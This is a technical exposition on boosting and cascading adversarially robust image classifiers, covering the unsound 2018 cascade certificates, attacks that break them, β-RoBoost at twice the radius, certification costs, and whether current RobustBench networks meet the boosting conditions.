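In ten dimensions, we could establish the condition at an input with 95% confidence by sampling about 6,100 random perturbations and finding no errors. For images, no feasible number of samples would be enough. Raising the permitted share of errors to 18% would require a larger ball with about 3,000 times the original radius, and that ball would contain images of every class.

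## What happened when cascades of robust classifiers were built?

The first cascades of neural networks, from 2018, used a wrong certification rule that made them seem much more robust than single networks. On handwritten digits, one of these cascades had certificates for 96% of test images, but an attack reduced its accuracy to 11%. The cascade had checked robustness only at the intended radius. Checking at twice that radius, as β-RoBoost does, removes the main flaw. Blum and colleagues tried this in 2022 with two rounds of linear classifiers and reported gains in robust accuracy of 5 to 22 percentage points.

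### The 2018 cascades

A certificate at x for radius γ is a proof that a classifier gives one label everywhere within γ of x. Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, trained networks to have such certificates at as many images as possible. This training penalized large weights so heavily that many of them fell to zero, which left much of each network unused. Wong and colleagues therefore divided the work among several networks:

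1. Train a network to have certificates at radius γ.
2. Remove the training examples where it has one, and train the next network on the rest.
3. Repeat for as many networks as desired.
4. To label z, use the first network that has a certificate at z.

The table shows some results on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images with pixel values from 0 to 1. "Robust error" here is the share of test images without a certificate for the right label.

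| Data and limit on changes | Single network: robust error | Single network: natural error | Cascade: robust error | Cascade: natural error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 per pixel | 5.0% | 1.4% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| MNIST, 0.3 per pixel | 43.1% | 14.9% | 33.6% | 33.6% |
| MNIST, Euclidean length 1.58 | 56.5% | 11.9% | 24.4% | 19.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 per pixel | 46.1% | 31.7% | 36.4% | 35.9% |
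| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 78.2% | 71.3% | 71.0% | 70.8% |

The cascades reduced the robust error in every case, but the natural error usually rose. In the first two rows, the cascade's two errors are identical, so every correctly labeled test image had a certificate. The last network probably gave nearly every image the same label, which would let it certify almost any input. The cascade would then have covered nearly all inputs, and the remaining errors would be natural errors that no further stage could correct.

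Wong and colleagues plotted the robust error after each stage for a small CIFAR-10 network, but gave numbers only for finished cascades. The networks they released give an idea of how much the later stages added. In one cascade of five small networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the best single network certified the correct label on 46.4% of test images, and the whole cascade on 56.7%. Even if the cascade's certificates are taken at face value, the other four networks added only about ten percentage points.

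### Why a certificate at one radius is not enough

Suppose the natural inputs are 0, labelled plus, and 5, labelled minus, and the adversary can move either by up to 1. The first classifier outputs plus from −1 to 1 and above 5, and minus everywhere else. It labels both inputs correctly, but it has a certificate for radius 1 only at 0, because its label changes just above 5. The cascade therefore removes 0 from the training data, and the second classifier, trained on 5 alone, labels everything minus.

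Now the adversary moves 0 to 0.5. The first classifier is still correct at 0.5, but it has no certificate there because its label changes at 1, which is within distance 1. The cascade moves on to the second classifier, which was never given the input 0. This classifier has a certificate everywhere, so the cascade returns minus, even though the certificate at 0 guaranteed that this move would not change the cascade's label.

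Mangal and colleagues used the counterexample described earlier to prove that the rule is unsound. In that counterexample, an earlier classifier takes over from a later one, whereas in the example here, a later classifier takes over from an earlier one. Either problem can occur even if every individual certificate is correct.

### Attacking the cascades

Mangal and colleagues designed an attack that perturbs an image so that the cascade uses the wrong network's label. It first finds the networks whose labels for the original image differ from the cascade's. For each one, it searches for a nearby image where that network has a certificate and no earlier network does. It can ignore networks that agree with the cascade on the original, because a certificate at the perturbed image would also cover the original, so both images would get the same label. The last network is an exception, since the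 cascade uses its label even without a certificate if no other network has one.

Computing certificates at every step of the search is slow, so Mangal and colleagues replaced them with a goal that is faster to compute, which raises the chosen network's score for its label and makes the earlier networks' scores as even as possible. On one cascade of seven networks, this cut the time per batch of 32 images from 4.34 minutes to 0.06. The faster search left the cascade with 7.7% accuracy, compared with 4.9% for the slower one, so the results below may understate the damage.

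They attacked the released networks, whose scores differ somewhat from those in the 2018 paper. These are the results for small networks, as shares of all test images:

| Data and limit on changes | Best single network, certified | Cascade, according to its certificates | Cascade, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 per pixel | 95.5% | 96.3% | 11.2% |
| MNIST, 0.3 per pixel | 56.2% | 65.4% | 7.7% |
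| MNIST, Euclidean length 1.58 | 43.5% | 75.6% | 43.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 per pixel | 46.4% | 56.7% | 50.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 20.6% | 28.3% | 23.8% |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean length 36/255 | 46.1% | 49.9% | 49.3% |

In every row, the cascades' accuracy under attack is lower than their certified accuracy, so some of the certificates are false. Their accuracy under attack is also below the best single network's certified accuracy in 7 of the 15 comparisons, all on MNIST, but above it in all seven on CIFAR-10. These results are more mixed than Mangal and colleagues' claim that the cascades are almost always less robust than their best single network. The CIFAR-10 results don't prove that the cascades are better, because a stronger attack might lower their accuracy further, whereas the single network's certificates hold against any attack.

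One likely reason for the collapse on MNIST is that the first network handled about 95% of the images at 0.1 per pixel, so the later networks learned only from the few unusual ones that remained. The first network's training did not protect its certificates at perturbed images, because these depend on its labels up to 0.2 away from the original. An adversary who breaks the first network's certificate can therefore pass almost any digit to a network trained on unusual ones. On CIFAR-10, the later networks learned from a larger and more typical share of the images.

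This test did not include the best-known result from 2018, a robust error of 36.4% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, because the released version of that cascade contained only one network.

### Voting with the same networks

A vote among networks can have sound certificates at the original radius, γ. Mangal and colleagues count the certified votes for the leading label, which are those from networks that have a certificate at x. If these outnumber the uncertified votes plus the certified votes for any other single label, the result cannot change within γ of x, because only uncertified networks can change their labels there.

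This rule did little for networks from the 2018 cascades. With equal votes, the six MNIST networks trained for perturbations of up to 0.1 per pixel had a joint certificate for the right label on only 0.01% of the test images. When Mangal and colleagues learned the weights from data, the first network usually got more than 99% of the weight, and the vote did no better than that network alone. This happens because cascade training gives each network the inputs that the others cannot handle, but voting requires several networks to be robust on the same input.

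Networks trained separately on all the data were instead too similar for a vote to help. A vote of three had certificates for 43.5% of the CIFAR-10 images at 2/255, compared with 46.4% for the best single network. A vote could help a lot if the classifiers were between these extremes. For example, if three classifiers are each robust on 50 of 100 inputs, and exactly two of them are robust on each of 75 inputs, then the vote is robust on all 75.

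### What changes at twice the radius

The 2018 cascades and β-RoBoost both label a received input z using the first classifier that is constant within γ of z. They differ in when they remove an input x from the training data. The 2018 cascades remove x if a classifier is constant within γ of x, while β-RoBoost requires the classifier to be constant within 2γ of x.

In the example with the inputs 0 and 5, β-RoBoost would remove 0 from the training data only if the first classifier labeled everything from −2 to 2 as plus. It does not, so 0 stays in the data with 5. The second classifier can then be a cut at 2.5, which is constant within distance 2 of both inputs. When the adversary moves 0 to 0.5, the first classifier again abstains, but the second now gives the right label. The resulting cascade has zero robust risk.

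The proof for β-RoBoost showed that a classifier constant within 2γ of x never passes a perturbation of x to a later classifier. An earlier classifier can still return a wrong label if it mislabels x, but β-RoBoost's bound already includes such errors.

Mangal and colleagues list Blum and colleagues' cascade among those with unsound certificates. The criticism applies if we treat a classifier's being constant within 2γ of x as a certificate for the whole cascade at x. But Blum and colleagues prove a bound only on the robust risk.

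One more check gives a sound certificate at x. After we find a classifier in the cascade that is constant within 2γ of x, we check that all the earlier ones give x the same label. At any perturbation z, each earlier classifier then either abstains or returns this label, and if they all abstain, the classifier we found returns it. This check takes only one ordinary evaluation per earlier classifier.

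The 2018 networks could also be used this way without retraining, at half the radius. A network that gives the same label to every input within 2/255 of an image can protect that image against changes of up to 1/255, if the cascade uses 1/255 as its radius for labelling inputs. However, a wrong label from an early network could override a correct one from a later network, and the small single network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 mislabelled 39% of the unperturbed images.

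### Two rounds of linear classifiers

Blum and colleagues tested β-RoBoost with linear support vector machines (SVMs), for which certification takes a single, exact calculation. If a linear classifier has weights w and no constant term, the distance from x to the separating plane is |w·x|/‖w‖. The label is constant within Euclidean distance r of x if the plane is more than r away.

The experiments compared the cascades with a single SVM on MNIST, where the task was to tell odd digits from even ones, and on make_moons, an artificial dataset of two interlocking half-circles.

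| Data | Radius γ | Robust accuracy of one SVM | Robust accuracy after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| make_moons | 0.1 | 84.78% | 89.86% |
| MNIST, odd or even | 0.5 | 73.9% | 80.05% |
| MNIST, odd or even | 1.0 | 48.1% | 70.12% |

The last row is the most interesting because the single SVM is robust on fewer than half of the images, and ordinary boosting has no guarantee in that case. It is also the only experiment with published code, which Montasser reprints in his thesis.

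The code trains the first SVM on the 60,000 MNIST training images and removes those more than a distance of 2γ = 2 from its plane, on either side. Like the theorem's filter, this step does not use the true labels. The code then trains a second SVM on the remaining images, whereas the theorem's version draws new data for the second round. The second SVM labels every input that reaches it. Accuracy is measured on the 10,000 held-out test images.

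The code doesn't count errors quite as the cascade's definition requires. Suppose a test image lies on the wrong side of the first plane, at a distance of 0.5. The adversary can move it another 0.5 away from the plane, to a distance of 1. The first SVM is then constant within γ = 1 (if we ignore ties at the plane itself), so the cascade returns that SVM's wrong label. But the code counts a first-round error only if the original image is more than 1 beyond the plane. It therefore passes this image to the second SVM, and counts a success if that SVM classifies it correctly at a distance of at least 1 from its own plane.

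The figure of 70.12% may therefore be too high. The code also has an error that could make it too low. It assumes that the adversary can always use the perturbation that is worst for the second SVM, but the same perturbation must also make the first SVM abstain, which may not be possible. Blum and colleagues don't report how many images either problem affects, so the exact robust accuracy of this cascade is unknown.

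The published results have no error bars. With 10,000 test images, the sampling error of each MNIST figure is about half a percentage point, much less than the reported gains. The make_moons results include neither the size of the test set nor the variation between random datasets, so it's hard to tell how reliable the five-point gain is.

The radius also affects how much a cascade can gain. Blum and colleagues chose radii smaller than the minimum distance between the classes, but robust realizability requires that distance to be more than 2γ. MNIST meets this stricter condition at both radii, because Wong and colleagues found that any two of its digits are at least 3.24 apart. At γ = 0.5, the classes are also more than 4γ = 2 apart, so a sufficiently flexible classifier could be correct and constant on every enlarged set. At γ = 1, this may be impossible for some pairs, and a cascade has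 more to gain from handling them in separate rounds.

### What certification costs

Checking whether a label is constant over a ball is much harder for neural networks than for linear classifiers. An exact check is NP-complete for networks built from ReLU units, which output max(x, 0). Faster methods compute a bound on how much the network's scores can change within the ball. They give a certificate if the bound is tight enough and are otherwise inconclusive.

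Of the common methods, interval bound propagation takes the least compute, about as much as two ordinary evaluations. It tracks the lowest and highest value that each unit can take, but these intervals can become very wide unless training keeps them narrow. Wong and colleagues used a method that replaces each ReLU unit with straight-line bounds. For limits on how much each pixel can change, the compute it needed originally grew with the square of the number of units, and on one graphics card it ran out of memory at about 50,000 units in a single layer. They made the compute grow in proportion to the number of units by estimating the bound from random projections, which handled a layer of 4.2 million units in less than a second.

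An estimate is good enough for training, but a certificate requires a real bound. At test time, we can compute the bound exactly, or enlarge the estimate enough that it is almost certainly a bound. The second option requires 6,572 estimates for a small MNIST network. To make them all valid with probability 99%, Wong and colleagues repeat each estimate ten times, with 200 projections per repetition, then take the largest result and enlarge it by 28%.

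Even with projections, training was slow. The residual network for CIFAR-10 took 1,685 seconds per pass through the data, or about 28 hours for all 60 passes. At that rate, the 30 rounds that β-RoBoost needs for β = 0.1 and a target risk of 0.1 would take five weeks, although current hardware is faster. Labelling an input can also require a certificate check for each of the 30 networks. With interval bounds, those 30 checks take about as much computation as 60 ordinary evaluations.

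Combining methods can reduce the computation needed for exact checks. An attack that finds two different labels in the ball proves that the classifier isn't constant there, and a fast-to-compute bound can often prove that it is. An exact solver is needed only for the cases that neither method settles.

A cascade at twice the radius also needs a certifier whose results are consistent between balls. If it gives a certificate within 2γ of x, it should also give one within γ of every z that the adversary can reach. An exact check does this automatically, since the smaller ball lies inside the larger one. Interval bounds do too when the limit applies to each pixel, because shrinking the input intervals never widens the later ones. The straight-line bounds can fail, as a network with one ReLU unit shows. Let its score be

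max(x, 0) − x/2 + 0.05,

with a positive score meaning plus. The score is never below 0.05, so the label is plus everywhere. On an interval from l to u that contains 0, the method replaces max(x, 0) with the lower bound u·x/(u − l).

Let γ = 0.5. Within 2γ = 1 of the input 0, the lower bound is x/2, so the score is at least 0.05 and the input has a certificate. Suppose the adversary moves the input to 0.3. The ball of radius 0.5 around 0.3 runs from −0.2 to 0.8, and on it the lower bound is 0.8x. The bound on the score is then 0.3x + 0.05, which is −0.01 at x = −0.2. The certificate therefore fails, and the cascade passes the input to a later network, even though the first network is constant.

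With such a certifier, a certificate at 2γ is not enough to justify removing an input from the training data. The filter would have to check that every perturbation of the input has a certificate at radius γ, which is harder.

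## Do today's trained networks meet the conditions?

The best image classifiers meet the numerical conditions for a first round of boosting, at least at half the radius benchmarks use. Benchmarks don't measure whether networks trained the same way would also meet them on the images left over from the first round.

If the adversary can change each pixel by up to 8/255, boosting needs a network whose predictions on a share β of the images stay constant under changes of up to 16/255 per pixel, and whose natural error is below β/2. A benchmark result at 8/255 therefore tests this condition only for an adversary limited to 4/255.

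### Robust accuracy at one radius and at two

RobustBench tests networks with AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks. An image counts towards robust accuracy if the network labels it correctly and all four attacks fail. The best CIFAR-10 network on the leaderboard is from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). It has a natural accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71% at 8/255, up from the 66% that Blum and colleagues quoted in 2022.

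On ImageNet, the standard limit is 4/255. The best network listed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) has a robust accuracy of 62.12% and a natural accuracy of 78.80%. In 2022, the figure for robust accuracy was 38%. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) reports that a model with a billion parameters, trained on a billion images, reached 71.0% under AutoAttack. The leaderboard has changed little since then, and its newest networks dated from 2024 when Bunzel surveyed it in July 2026.

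On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, some networks are now robustly correct on more than half of the images at the benchmark radius. In 2022, this was true only on CIFAR-10. This level of robust accuracy is enough for α-Boost if the learner also reaches it on every reweighted version of the data.

Results at twice the benchmark radius are rarer. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) measured the robustness of CIFAR-10 networks at both radii in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*. Their best network was robust on 58.04% of the images at 8/255 and on 26.57% at 16/255.

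Standard adversarial training directly against changes of 16/255 raised a small network's robust accuracy at that size from 16% to 27%, but lowered its natural accuracy from 81% to 65%. Addepalli and colleagues attribute this loss to attacks that change what a picture appears to show. At 16/255, an attack can make a frog look partly like a deer, but standard training still penalizes the network for any answer other than "frog". Their own method lets the network's prediction move some way towards "deer" on such pictures, which preserves natural accuracy. But β-RoBoost needs the label to stay the same across the whole enlarged set, however the pictures look to people, so their method by design relaxes the property that boosting requires.

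The 73.71% network would qualify at 16/255 if it were constant on more than 12.64% of the images, which is twice its natural error of 6.32% and about a sixth of its robust share at 8/255. Every CIFAR-10 network that Addepalli and colleagues tested at both radii kept at least 28% of its robust share. At that rate, the 73.71% network would be robust on about 21% of the images, well above the threshold. This is only an extrapolation, because robustness can fall off at different rates. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) found that moving away from the benchmark radius changes the rank of nearly every defence, and that all ten of their ImageNet models moved by at least two places.

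### Is the natural error small enough?

Robust accuracy is not quite the same as β, which also counts images on which the network is constant but wrong. If p is the robust accuracy and e the natural error, β lies between p and p + e. This gives a simple test:

- If e is below p/2, the network qualifies.
- If e is at least p, it fails, even if it is constant around every image it gets wrong.
- In between, the answer depends on how many of its errors are constant.

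A network with p above two thirds always meets the conditions, because e is at most 1 − p. Wang's model therefore meets them for half the radius of the attack used against it, whatever its natural accuracy.

The table shows the test applied to published results. It includes networks by Addepalli and colleagues for SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and Imagenette (ten ImageNet classes), and a quickly trained network from *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025). The target radius is half the radius used in the measurement.

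| Data and source | Radius measured | Target radius | Robust accuracy p | Natural error e | First round qualifies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Bartoldson and colleagues | 8/255 | 4/255 | 73.7% | 6.3% | yes |
| ImageNet, Bunzel | 4/255 | 2/255 | 62.1% | 21.2% | yes |
| SVHN, Addepalli and colleagues | 12/255 | 6/255 | 33.6% | 5.4% | yes |
| CIFAR-10, Addepalli and colleagues | Euclidean length 1 | 0.5 | 34.5% | 14.7% | yes |
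| CIFAR-10, Addepalli and colleagues | 16/255 | 8/255 | 26.6% | 14.7% | depends |
| Imagenette, Addepalli and colleagues | 16/255 | 8/255 | 31.8% | 17.0% | depends |
| CIFAR-100, Addepalli and colleagues | 16/255 | 8/255 | 12.0% | 34.3% | no |
| CIFAR-10, *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* | 16/255 | 8/255 | 25.9% | 41.6% | no |

The network in the fifth row comes very close to qualifying. With a natural error of 14.68%, it needs β above 29.36%, and its robust accuracy accounts for only 26.57%. It would qualify if it is also constant around a fifth of the images it gets wrong. It is constant around 31% of the images it gets right, but the images it gets wrong tend to lie nearer to places where the label changes, so their share may be below a fifth.

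Much of the natural error comes from training for robustness. The best ordinary network that Bunzel lists for CIFAR-10 gets 0.5% of images wrong. On average, robust networks have a natural accuracy 7.6 percentage points lower than ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and 8.5 points lower on ImageNet. An average ImageNet network on the leaderboard, with 46.7% robust accuracy and a natural error of 26.9%, falls in the uncertain range.

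### Attacks and certificates

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, note that accuracies measured by attack, like those in the table, are only upper bounds on true robust accuracy. A CIFAR-10 network built with the MeanSparse method scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to the method reduced this to 73.10%. The ImageNet network in the table also uses MeanSparse. It needs only 42.4% to qualify, so it would still qualify after a drop of that size.

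A more serious difficulty is that β-RoBoost needs certificates, which a failed attack doesn't provide. If the network is constant around an image but the certifier fails to prove it, the image goes on to the next round. A working cascade therefore depends on the share of images that can be certified.

Certified shares are much lower. Only one CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench lists a provable figure, 32.24% at 8/255. The same network scores 32.64% under AutoAttack, so the certificates cover almost all the images on which it withstands the attack. But it gets 55% of unperturbed images wrong, far more than p, and clearly fails the test. Among the single networks that Wong and colleagues trained in 2018, the one for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 is in the uncertain range, with 53.9% certified and a natural error of 31.7%. The one for MNIST at 0.1 per pixel passes easily.

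Some networks are accurate enough and some are easy enough to certify, but none of the CIFAR-10 examples is both. A cascade at 4/255 would need a network close to the one in the first row of the table, with certificates for a good part of its 73.7%.

### The images left over

A learner has to meet its guarantee on every robustly realizable distribution, and the second round is the first test of this. Suppose we used the 73.71% network as the first stage of a cascade for changes of up to 4/255 and could certify it perfectly. It would leave at most 2,629 of the 10,000 test images for the second stage. It misclassifies 632 test images without any attack, so its natural error on the remainder could be as high as 24%. A second network with that natural error would qualify only if it were constant on more than 48% of the remaining images, and the first network was constant on none of them.

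The second network should be able to do better on natural error. An ordinary network with 99.5% accuracy makes at most 50 mistakes on the whole test set, so it gets at most 1.9% of the remaining images wrong. It is uncertain how much of this accuracy a network would keep if it were trained to be robust on those images.

α-Boost raises the same question more gradually. Take 8/255 as the target radius, and suppose the network's robust accuracy were also 73.71% on the training images. If the learner returned the same network every time, the images on which it fails would carry 31% of the weight after one round and more than half after five. From then on, only a network that is robust on some of those images could keep the process going.

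Wong and colleagues and Blum and colleagues did retrain on leftover examples when building their cascades, but their results for the finished cascades don't show how often a later network was constant, or wrong, on the examples it received. It would tell us more to repeat the training of a strong network on the images left by the first, then report how often the new network is constant and how often it is wrong on fresh images of the same kind.

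There is enough data to try it. Bartoldson and colleagues trained on 300 million synthetic images. If their network did no better on those than on the test set, the filter would leave about 79 million for the second round. Training thirty such networks would also take far less computation than scaling up a single one to match people. Their best network took somewhat over 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train, so thirty would take a little over 3 × 10²². From their measurements of how robustness grows with scale, they estimate that a single network would need about 10³⁰.

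### How far apart are the classes?

Robust realizability at 8/255 requires natural images with different labels to be more than 16/255 apart, meaning that at least one pixel value differs by more than that. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* measured the smallest such distance between training images in 2020:

| Data | Nearest images with different labels | Largest radius below which this sample is robustly realizable |
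|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 54/255 | 27/255 |
| SVHN | 24/255 | 12/255 |
| ImageNet, reduced to a few broad classes | 46/255 | 23/255 |

For CIFAR-10, the distance is also above 32/255, so a classifier could be right on every training image and constant on each enlarged set. For SVHN at 8/255, a classifier that is right on every training image could not be constant on the enlarged sets of both images in the closest pairs.

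These are minimum distances in finite samples, and a larger sample can only lower them. Bartoldson and colleagues found a reason for doubt when they examined the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack fooled their network. They showed the attacked versions to three members of their team and to GPT-4, and judged that 727 no longer fit their labels. About 280 of these looked enough like a wrong class that most of the people made the same mistake as the network. Addepalli and colleagues had assumed that changes of 8/255 are too small for people to notice. Attacks on more robust networks appear to alter features that people also use.

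This refutes robust realizability if the true rule c labels images as people do, because an allowed change then alters or destroys the label of about 7% of the test images. A different rule can also satisfy the definition if it agrees with people on natural images and keeps the original label across each perturbation set. Such a rule exists as long as no two natural images with different labels share a perturbation, but it has to label some pictures as horses that people would call something else. No suitable rule exists if one of those pictures, or one close to it, can occur naturally with the label people would give it.

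The study was small, and all its participants were researchers on the project. Still, it agrees with their scaling estimate that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with unlimited data and computation. Boosting would make the problem worse because it gives more weight to failures. The 727 images are 7% of the test set but 28% of the failures, and in the α-Boost example they would have about 15% of the weight after five rounds.

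### The isoperimetric objection

Another objection is that in high dimensions, no classifier can be constant around even a small share of the inputs and still be accurate. This is provable for some distributions. Suppose the inputs have a standard Gaussian distribution (independent coordinates with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), with each of two labels applying to half of them. Let the intended radius be 2 in Euclidean distance, so the enlarged set has radius 4, and suppose a classifier h is constant on the enlarged sets of 10% of the inputs.

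One label, say plus, accounts for at least half of that 10%. Call these inputs P. They have probability at least 5%, and h labels everything within distance 4 of P plus. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a result from the 1970s, says that among all sets with a given probability, those on one side of a plane gain the least when we add every point within a fixed distance. A set of this kind with probability 5% starts 1.645 standard deviations from the centre. Moving its boundary by 4 takes it to 2.355 on the other side, so

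Pr( h(x) = plus ) ≥ Φ(−1.645 + 4) = Φ(2.355) ≈ 99.1%,

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below t. Since only half of the inputs are truly plus, h gets at least 49% of them wrong, and the limit for boosting with β = 0.1 is 5%.

This calculation does not depend on the number of dimensions, but when there are many dimensions, a distance of 4 is small compared with the length of a typical input. With 3,072 coordinates, a typical input has length 55, so a distance of 4 is about 7% of that length. The effect weakens as the number of labels grows. By the same argument, one label covers at least 95% of the inputs when there are ten labels, and at least 61% when there are 1,000.

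The theorem does not contradict β-RoBoost, because this distribution is not robustly realizable. Gaussian inputs occur everywhere, so there are natural inputs within distance 2 of any place where the true label changes. This argument does not apply when there is a large enough gap between the classes. For instance, if we remove all inputs whose first coordinate lies between −2 and 2 and label the rest by the sign of that coordinate, any two inputs with different labels are more than 4 apart, and a cut at 0 has zero robust risk at radius 2. A cut at −2 also makes no natural errors, and it is constant within distance 4 of every plus input, which gives β = 1/2.

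The isoperimetric inequality still applies to the original Gaussian. The region within distance 4 of the plus inputs has 97.7% of the Gaussian's probability, but nearly all the probability added by expanding the region lies in the gap, where inputs no longer occur. The gap held 95% of the original distribution before it was deleted. Whether the objection applies to images depends on whether they fill the space between classes. The distances measured on CIFAR-10 suggest that they mostly don't, and so does a network that resists known attacks on 73.7% of the images with a natural error of 6.3%.

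Salvatore and colleagues make a related geometric argument about the networks themselves. They collected images, many of them resembling noise, to which a network assigns a given class with over 90% confidence. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, these images vary in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, compared with about ten for real photographs of one class. The region these images occupy is so large that it comes close to every image, which would explain why small changes to an image are enough to move it into the region. Across 18 networks, those with smaller regions had higher robust accuracy.

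This is evidence about why trained networks are fragile, but it doesn't set an upper limit on β. In the simplified model, a random image is still about 7 units of Euclidean distance from a region that extends in every direction, while changing every pixel by 16/255 moves an image only 3.5 units.
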